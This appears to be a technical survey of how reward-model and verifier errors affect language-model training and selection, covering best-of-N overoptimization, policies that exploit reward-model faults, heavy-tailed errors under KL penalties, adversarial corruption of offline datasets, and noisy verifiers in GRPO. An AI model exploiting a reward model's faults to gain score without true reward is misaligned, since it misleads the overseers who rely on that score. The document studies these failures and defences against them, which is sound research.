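Suppose a base policy π₀ produced the answers in the data, and a reward model has a root mean square error of e on those answers. The learner wants to use the model to judge a different policy π. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how far π departs from the data with the coverage coefficient

κ = Σ_y π(y)² / π₀(y).

κ is the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π. It equals 1 if π is the same as the base policy π₀. If π gives only answers from a group that makes up 1% of the base policy's output, and keeps their relative proportions, each of those answers is 100 times as likely under π as under π₀, so κ is 100.

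Write Δ(y) for the size of the reward model's error on answer y. The average error under π has a simple limit:

1. The average is Σ π(y)·Δ(y), which equals Σ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)] · Δ(y). This turns it into an average over the base policy's answers.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares.
3. Under the base policy, the root mean square of the ratio is √κ and that of the error is e.

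The average error under π is therefore at most √κ · e. With κ = 100 and e = 0.05, this bound is 0.5, or half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The error reaches the bound if the model is wrong by 0.5 on the 1% of answers that π uses and exactly right on the rest, since its root mean square error is then √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. A designer who checked 100 of the base policy's answers would expect to find only one error.

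A learner can't remove this loss by using the same reward model more cleverly. Suppose A and B are two separate groups of answers, each making up 1% of the base policy's output, and the reward model scores every answer 0.5. In World 1, answers in A have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0.5. In World 2, answers in B have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0.5. The reward model's root mean square error is 0.05 in both worlds, and the learner sees the same scores, so it behaves the same way in both. It can't choose answers from A more than half the time and also choose answers from B more than half the time, so in at least one world its expected reward is at least 0.25 below the best possible.

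Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for any base policy. For any κ from 16 up to the largest value that the base policy allows, every method loses at least

¼ · √κ · e

on some problem, compared with a policy whose coverage coefficient is at most κ. In the example this is 0.125. The bound holds however many answers the method samples, because further samples come with scores from the same faulty model.

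### Why best-of-N selection gets worse

Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Each answer has N chances to appear, so the method can make it at most N times as likely as before. Its own coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the reward model can mislead it by up to √N · e. A small N limits this error but may miss the good answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound that Huang and colleagues prove is of order

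κ/N + √N · e,

apart from a logarithmic factor, where κ belongs to the policy used for comparison. With κ = 10 and e = 0.001, this formula gives 0.11 for N = 100, 0.04 for N = 740, 0.10 for N = 10,000 and 1 for N = 1,000,000.

A made-up case shows how the decline happens. The base policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, and the score and true reward for a good answer are both 0.9. One answer in 10,000 exploits a fault in the reward model, so its score is 1 but its true reward is 0. All other answers have a score and a true reward of 0. The reward model's root mean square error is only 0.01.

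| N | Chance of returning the faulty answer | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The average score keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the score gets no warning. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which κ stays small but best-of-N loses at least order e^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, even with the ideal N. At e = 0.001, this loss is of order 0.01, while the lower bound for all methods is of order 0.001.

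### Penalising poor coverage

Their alternative method aims for the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) · max( 0, (score(y) − λ)/β ).

The designer chooses β, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all policies, this one maximises

average score − β(κ − 1)/2,

so it gives up some of the score to keep its own coverage coefficient low. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it treats high scores with suspicion when few of the base policy's answers support them.

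In the made-up case with β = 0.05, λ is about 0.40. Good answers become 10 times as likely and the faulty answer 12 times as likely, which raises its probability to only 0.12%. All other answers get zero probability. The average true reward is 0.90.

To sample from this policy, the method first estimates λ from N draws. It then accepts each answer with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β). In this example, it accepts about one in 12. A larger N makes the estimate of λ more accurate but doesn't change the target policy, so extra computation doesn't push the policy towards the faulty answer.

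If β is about e/√κ, the loss is at most of order √κ · e, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Achieving this takes on the order of √κ/e samples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The designer rarely knows κ or e, so β needs tuning. Best-of-N can't achieve the √κ · e rate in general, even when the designer knows both.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions, with 8,192 draws per question. On school mathematics problems, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The setup gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because it uses the best β for each case but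 keeps N fixed.

The small differences fit the theory. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy makes every right answer more likely by the same factor. The largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) then equals its average, κ, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N also attains a loss of order √κ · e, up to a logarithmic factor.

### False records in a fixed dataset

An adversary who can edit a dataset can choose where to put the errors. In the model of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary inspects all the records and replaces a fraction η of them with anything it likes. For problems with H steps whose rewards and transitions are linear in d features, every method then loses at least order

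d · H · η

on some problem, even with unlimited data.

The factor of d arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose a dataset covers 100 machine settings equally and 1% of its records are false. The adversary can replace every record of one setting, making that setting look perfect or useless. In general, the least-tested of d settings has at most 1/d of the records, so the adversary can falsify a share dη of them. Once d reaches 1/η, no useful guarantee is possible. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the designer decides in advance how often each setting appears. A strong adversary gains the same factor of d in an online linear bandit.

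How close a learner can get to this limit depends on coverage. If the data explore every direction of the feature space about equally, the method of Zhang and colleagues has a loss of order dη, apart from factors of H. If the data cover only the policy used for comparison, their bound is of order √(κη), apart from factors of d and H. Here κ is a stricter measure than the average above. In a problem with finitely many states, it is the largest ratio between the two policies' visits to any state and action. With κ near 1 and η = 1%, the square root is 0.1, and halving the bound requires cutting the number of false records to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid the square root.

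A fixed corruption budget C does less harm as the dataset grows. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) show that corrupted rewards and transitions add a loss of order dC/n in the linear case, where d is the number of features and n is the number of episodes, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. With 25 features and a budget of 100, dC/n is 0.25 for 10,000 episodes and 0.0025 for a million. If every record has an error of ε, C grows in proportion to n and the added loss stays at order dε.

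Corrupting only the transitions also adds a loss of order C/n. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a learner that knows the rewards but has to learn how the states change. Its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H. Both C/n results assume that the data cover the whole model class well.

The 2023 method gives each record a weight. A record that resembles many others gets full weight, and one with an unusual state and action gets less, because a false value there could not be detected by checking it against other records. The weights depend on one another, so the algorithm recalculates them until they converge. The theory requires C as an input, but in experiments Ye and colleagues tuned the corresponding setting instead. Across three simulated walking and running robots and four kinds of corruption,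 the learner's average score was 2,213 with weights and 1,084 without them.

Human preference data follow the same pattern. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) obtains a nearly optimal dependence on η with uniform coverage, and a loss of order √η under a much weaker assumption. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend this to several agents, each with its own preferences between two recorded sequences of play. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs. The gap is nearly proportional to η with uniform coverage and of order √η with weaker coverage.

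Even the weaker condition requires the data to cover both an equilibrium and what happens when any one agent departs from it. From records of good joint play alone, the learner can't tell whether a departure would increase the departing agent's reward. Comparison data must also include pairs that differ in a feature if the learner is to infer that feature's value from the votes, however often the feature appears.

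### What fails without coverage

If an action never appears in the data, its reward could be anything, so no method can be guaranteed to compete with a policy that relies on it. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of each action's value, and lowers it more when there are fewer relevant records. Zhang and colleagues show that, given enough clean data, such a learner competes with every policy the data cover, even if none of them is optimal.

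With false records, the learner must also know how many to expect. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records of two arms. Arm A appears 100 times and always succeeds, while arm B appears 9,900 times and succeeds half the time. Two worlds fit these records:

- In World 1 every record is true, and A is better by 0.5.
- In World 2 arm A always fails, but an adversary has changed all 100 of its records, which is 1% of the data. Arm B is better by 0.5.

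A learner whose loss shrinks to zero on clean datasets must choose A, so it loses 0.5 in World 2, even though 99% of the records there come from B, the better arm. A learner that expects up to 1% of the records to be false can choose B, but it then loses 0.5 if the data were clean. An online learner would try A again. When the data cover the whole feature space, the method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need to know η, because changing a small fraction of the dataset can't replace all the records of any arm.

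### Resampling until a verifier accepts

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers is a reward model with two scores. Practitioners often sample answers from a language model until the verifier accepts one. Let s be the language model's success rate on a question, and let TPR = 1 − FNR be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.

1. A draw is right and accepted with probability s · TPR.
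2. A draw is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − s) · FPR.
3. Rejected draws have no effect on the final answer, so the chance that the accepted answer is right is

accuracy = s · TPR / ( s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR ).

With s = 0.1, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.05, this is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive an equivalent result in terms of Youden's index J and show that the expected number of draws is 1 divided by the acceptance rate, which here is 1/0.135, or about 7.4. More computation can't raise the accuracy, because the process stops at the first accepted answer and each accepted answer has the same one-in-three chance of being wrong.

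The limit depends mainly on false positives. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR, which is 18 in this example. Removing all false negatives would raise the limit only from 67% to 69%, while reaching 99% would require an FPR of about 0.1%. The limit also falls quickly on harder questions. With the same verifier, it is 95% for s = 0.5, 15% for s = 0.01 and 2% for s = 0.001.

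With a fixed number of draws, N, the effect is more gradual. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a method that picks one of the accepted answers at random and fails if there are none. The table applies this method to the example.

| N | Success rate with FPR = 5% | Success rate with FPR = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 34% | 38% |
| 20 | 63% | 85% |
| 100 | 67% | over 99.9% |

The paper proves that the two columns differ by at most N times the false positive rate. A verifier can therefore look almost perfect in a small trial even when a larger budget would run into the limit.

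Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems whose tests miss some errors. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy also had higher false positive rates (FPR). Weak models are therefore disadvantaged by both a lower s and a higher FPR, and Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of resampling lets them match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model.

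They also found that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when a false positive is penalized. A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this effect. Suppose half the questions have s = 0.5 and half have s = 0.01, with the same verifier as before. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and no answer 0. The first few attempts mostly yield accepted answers to easy questions, and these are usually right. Later attempts mostly add accepted answers to hard questions, and 85% of those are wrong. The average score per question peaks at about 0.34 with four or five attempts and falls to 0.10 with unlimited attempts.

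### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Designers who train a language model on a reward model's scores often subtract a penalty proportional to KL(π, π₀), the divergence of the trained policy from the starting one. The penalty keeps the policy close to the data in one sense, but it doesn't limit κ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty, with no more true reward than the starting policy.

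The KL penalty for using a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose the starting policy produces an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy shifts a small probability q to such answers. The average score rises by at least about q·t, while the KL divergence is roughly q · ln(q·t²).

| Error (t) | Starting probability | New probability (q) | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient (κ) |
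|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 100 | 0.13 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 | 10⁸ |

The score rises and the divergence shrinks with each row, so each policy has a higher penalized score than the one above it, whatever fixed weight the penalty has. Each policy still behaves like the starting policy at least 99% of the time, so the true reward hardly changes. The coverage coefficient κ grows enormously, and a penalty on it would rule these policies out.

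The penalty works when errors are light-tailed. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above t has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). Moving probability q to answers with errors that large raises the score by about q·t but adds about q·t²/2 to the divergence, so when t is large, the penalty outweighs the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, the optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty weakens.

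They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that later sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in real data. The theorem shows that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but training would still have to find them and is unlikely to sample an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹². A reward bounded between 0 and 1 can't have errors of this size, though the ordinary loss of up to √κ · e remains.

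### Errors that speed up learning

All these bounds treat an error as harmful or at best neutral. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors help policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on rewards. In the simplest version of policy gradient, each answer has a number called a logit, and a higher logit relative to the others means a higher probability. Training changes the logit at a rate of

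probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

A common mediocre answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 20%, and all the others have reward −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.28 and the best answer's at 0.016, so the best answer becomes less likely at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning almost stops.

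Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1. That answer's logit falls slightly, the best answer's logit still rises, and the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If p is the best answer's initial probability, training takes at least order p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most order 1/p with the faulty one. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks and, ignoring constants, is ten when p is 10⁻¹³.

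This is compatible with the lower bounds, which apply to the best possible learner. An error in the reward adds no information about the true reward. It helps here only because policy gradient makes poor use of a correct reward. The proof also assumes a single question, exact gradients, and answers that share no features.

In the same analysis, some reward errors make little difference. An answer wrongly scored below the policy's current average usually gains no probability, and a wrong score for a very rare answer hardly affects training. The guarantee for rare answers weakens exponentially with training time, so it doesn't cover long runs. Best-of-N with a large N is far more sensitive to such answers because it samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. By contrast, a middling score for a common bad answer can stall learning even if the best answer has a higher score.

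Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the model learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Developers usually judge a reward model by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. Its result depends on the policy, so the same reward model can rate well for one language model and badly for another.

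They compared the two measures by training four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the largest improvement. But its correlation with the improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative, so a reward model with higher accuracy can produce a worse policy.

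## Training language models with verifiers that err at random

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model trains on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. This program, the verifier, sometimes makes mistakes. In the simplest case, the mistakes are random flips of its verdict at fixed rates.

### How GRPO works

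GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the model makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

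If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Many versions add the KL penalty from the previous section, as well as clipping, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the probability of any token (a word or part of a word).

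### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad and colleagues derive how w, the share of wrong answers to a question, changes during training. They assume small updates, large groups and no KL penalty.

1. A right answer has an average observed reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one has FPR. The difference between them is J.
2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, σ, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ.
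3. Let the logit ln(w/(1−w)) stand for the model's tendency to answer wrongly. An average update changes it in proportion to −w(1−w) · J/σ. The factor w(1−w) is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because there is then little to compare.
4. A small change in the logit changes w by w(1−w) times as much.

Together these give

rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1−w)²,

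where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers therefore falls towards 0 if J is above 0, stays put if J is 0, and grows towards 1 if J is below 0.

With a perfect verifier, the model improves about 12 times as fast on a question it gets right half the time as on one it gets right 5% of the time. If the model never answers correctly, w stays at 1 even with a perfect verifier, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

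The sign of J still determines the direction of learning when there are several kinds of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers disappear more slowly if they are spread over many kinds. Among the right answers, the kind most common at the start crowds out the others, even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

### A slowdown of 1/J or 1/J²

If σ stays about the same, the formula implies that halving J doubles the number of updates needed. Under the 1/J² rule for finite samples, halving J quadruples the number of trials. The two results differ because the formula describes only the average update and omits its random part.

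Every real update is partly random because it depends on which answers the model samples and which mistakes the verifier makes. Rad and colleagues note that the random part due to sampling shrinks as 1/√G, where G is the number of answers in a group. If J falls from 1 to 0.5 and the learning rate stays the same, training takes twice as many updates. The random parts of these extra updates accumulate, so runs vary more around the predicted path. Doubling the group size brings this variation back to its old level. The model then writes twice as many answers per update over twice as many updates, so the total number of answers grows by a factor of four, which is 1/J².

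Halving the learning rate instead has the same result, because it doubles the number of updates again. If the clean runs were already steadier than necessary, a designer can accept the extra variation and lengthen training only by a factor of 1/J.

### Python problems with a noisy verifier

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. The verifier ran each program against tests, and they then flipped its verdicts at chosen rates. Each run used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 updates, which is two passes through the problems. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

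| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The fall at J = −0.1 is steep for such a small negative J, and truncation may have contributed. The training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit, so if a deteriorating model writes longer answers, it loses the reward for correct answers more often and J falls further.

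The theory also predicts that all runs with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still well below the clean run when training stopped.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which the formula explains by their larger σ. If the model gets 12.8% of its answers right, a verifier with only false negatives passes 3.8% of all answers, and σ is 0.19. One with only false positives passes 74%, and σ is 0.44. The initial speed is then 52% of the clean speed with false negatives and 23% with false positives. The measured improvements were 40% and 23% of the clean improvement, respectively.

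Late in training the order reverses. When nearly all answers are right, a verifier without false negatives gives almost constant rewards, so σ is tiny and the same J has a larger effect. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of updates, compared with 1/t when there are false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite these rates to support their finding that false negatives are more tolerable, but the rates favour the verifier with false positives. The early difference in σ explains the finding better, because the model still got most problems wrong when training ended.

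### Four ways to flip the same share of results

Verifiers with the same flip rate can differ in which verdicts they get wrong together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four such error patterns on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems with 16 answers per group and no KL penalty. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no properly marked block of code. They flipped test results but left the −0.25 penalty unchanged.

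The table shows the average reward on 90 held-out problems at the last checkpoint, with 10% of results flipped. The number of training runs is in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean reward) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
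| One test for one answer | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For both models, errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors in single answers. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

To test flips of whole groups, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B three to six times at each noise rate. They averaged the reward over two fixed late checkpoints, so that noisy and clean runs had the same chance of a lucky result.

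| Groups flipped | J | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The paper's title claims more certainty than these intervals support. The average loss at 20% noise is under one point, but the data are also compatible with a loss of almost three points. The intervals reflect differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so they don't cover the uncertainty from testing on new problems. At 50% noise, the runs varied so much that the interval extends past the largest possible loss.

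Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but that experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group of answers, they randomly decided whether to turn all failures into passes and, separately, whether to turn all passes into failures. If only one of these changes happens, every answer gets the same reward, so the advantages are zero. If both happen, every reward in the group is reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either case, so the training signal stays the same.

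### Why flipping a whole group does less harm

When every reward in a group changes from r to 1 − r, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one. At f = 10% and 48 questions per batch, about five questions push the model in the wrong direction.

Flips of single answers also multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − 2f, but they change the standard deviation too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that independent flips multiply the average GRPO update by

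J · (clean standard deviation) / (observed standard deviation).

If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, flipping 10% of individual verdicts at random raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.22 to 0.35. This halves the average update. Flipping every verdict in 10% of groups instead reduces the average update to 80% of its size without noise.

Flipping single verdicts also creates reward differences between equally correct answers. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right. A clean verifier rewards them equally, so the model doesn't change. Flipping every verdict in the group also leaves the rewards equal. But if each verdict flips independently with a probability of 10%, at least one answer is marked wrong in 81% of such groups. If only one is marked wrong, its advantage is about −3.9, so the update strongly discourages a right answer. These false updates cancel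 on average, but they add noise to training. They become more frequent as the model improves, because more groups are entirely right.

### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

Tolerance to noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, when the rewards were reversed on 40% of training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

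El Mansouri and colleagues found similar variation when they flipped individual verdicts independently. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each of the last two columns gives accuracy first without a correction for noise, then with one.

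| Model | Test | Clean | J = 0.7 (FPR 10%, FNR 20%) | J = 0.3 (FPR 30%, FNR 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4 → 71.2% | 62.2 → 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8 → 71.0% | 50.2 → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7 → 43.3% | 34.2 → 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0 → 51.7% | 52.6 → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5 → 45.2% | 24.9 → 31.6% |

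At J = 0.3 without correction, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27. J is the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

Noise can lower final accuracy even when the theory predicts only a delay, because training has a fixed budget. If noise multiplies the speed of learning by J, then 1,410 updates at J = 0.3 take the model about as far as 420 clean updates would. The delay has little effect on final accuracy if a clean run levels off well before the end, but it lowers final accuracy if accuracy is still rising when the run stops.

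A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. The reward pulls the model away from its starting policy with a force that shrinks with J, while the penalty pulls it back with a force that doesn't depend on the verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under GRPO the balance point is always lower with noise than without. At that point,

odds of a right answer = starting odds · exp( J/(βσ) ),

where β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards there. More training doesn't move the balance point.

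The size of this loss depends on β. For a question that the model initially gets right 20% of the time, the formula with β = 0.5 and the table's error rates gives a final accuracy of almost 100% with a perfect verifier, 84% at J = 0.7 and 46% at J = 0.3. With β = 0.05, all three are above 99.9%. The formula assumes that each update finds the ideal policy for that question, which real training doesn't achieve. Still, it suggests that a weak penalty causes little loss by itself, so a large loss with a weak penalty probably has another cause, such as too few updates.

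The experiments fit this only in part. Plesner and colleagues trained without a penalty and saw small losses at up to 30% noise, though their errors were also the milder, whole-group kind. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, without clipping. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of the noisy, uncorrected run by about six points, so part of the measured loss may come from the setup. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing in the same setup, which neither the budget nor the penalty explains.

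### How well corrections work

El Mansouri and colleagues train on the corrected reward, (observed reward − FPR)/J. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the FPR term and leaves every advantage multiplied by 1/J. This is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the penalty weight by J. It restores the balance between reward and penalty that clean rewards would give, but also magnifies the random part of each update.

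The correction helped in all ten noisy cases in the table. For the four models with large losses at J = 0.3, it recovered between a quarter and a half of the loss. Llama-3.2-1B did better with the correction at J = 0.7 than with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest this is a regularising effect. The correction can't have supplied information that clean rewards lacked, but it may have helped by weakening the penalty, if the penalty was also limiting performance in the clean run.

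They then replaced the artificial flips with two reward models whose error rates they had estimated on labelled examples. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one language model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction unless the designer also adjusts the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues ran all three versions with Qwen3-0.6B:

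| Source of the reward | No correction | Corrected reward only | Corrected reward and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flips (FPR 20%, FNR 10%) | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| First reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Second reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The first two columns should be equal, because the advantages are the same in both. They differ by up to 3.7 points, which suggests how much results vary by chance between runs. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points over no correction. It helped in all three cases, so the improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

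*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two corrections for verifier errors. The backward correction adjusts the rewards so that their average matches what an error-free verifier would give, and it requires both the false positive and false negative rates. The forward correction reweights the terms of the update so that its average direction matches the one error-free rewards would produce, and it requires only the false negative rate.

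A simple weighting shows why one rate can be enough. Each accepted answer gets a weight equal to the FNR, and each rejected answer gets a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 20%, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The verifier accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so the average weight of a right answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average weight of a wrong answer is −J for any FPR. The average update therefore moves probability from wrong answers to right ones.

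Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward one learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

During training, a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, to estimate the false negative rate (FNR). Gupta and Joshi say this sample is about 10% of the rejections. They report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With real verifiers, the improvement over the rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

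### The puzzle of random rewards

If a reward is a coin toss, J is zero and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

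Coin tosses carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

One explanation is that clipping favours whatever the model already does often. Plesner and colleagues work out the average update when half of all groups flip. It is zero while a token's probability stays within the clipping limits, and beyond them it pulls the probability back. If the limits are 20% either way, a token with a probability of 90% can fall below the lower limit of 72% but can't exceed the upper limit of 108%, so the average update can only pull it up. A token with a probability of 1% can cross either limit, so the update can pull it up or down. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and supporters of this explanation argue that strengthening this habit raises its accuracy. Rad and colleagues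 find that clipping has no first-order effect when updates are small, so this explanation only works if updates are large enough to reach the limits.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a test without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. Contamination would also fit the fact that the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, but it doesn't explain how random rewards lead the model to use what it remembers. Clipping could be the mechanism, so both explanations may be partly right.

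The third explanation attributes the gains to the strength of the model. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. They also find gains in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that contamination of Qwen models does not fully explain the gains.

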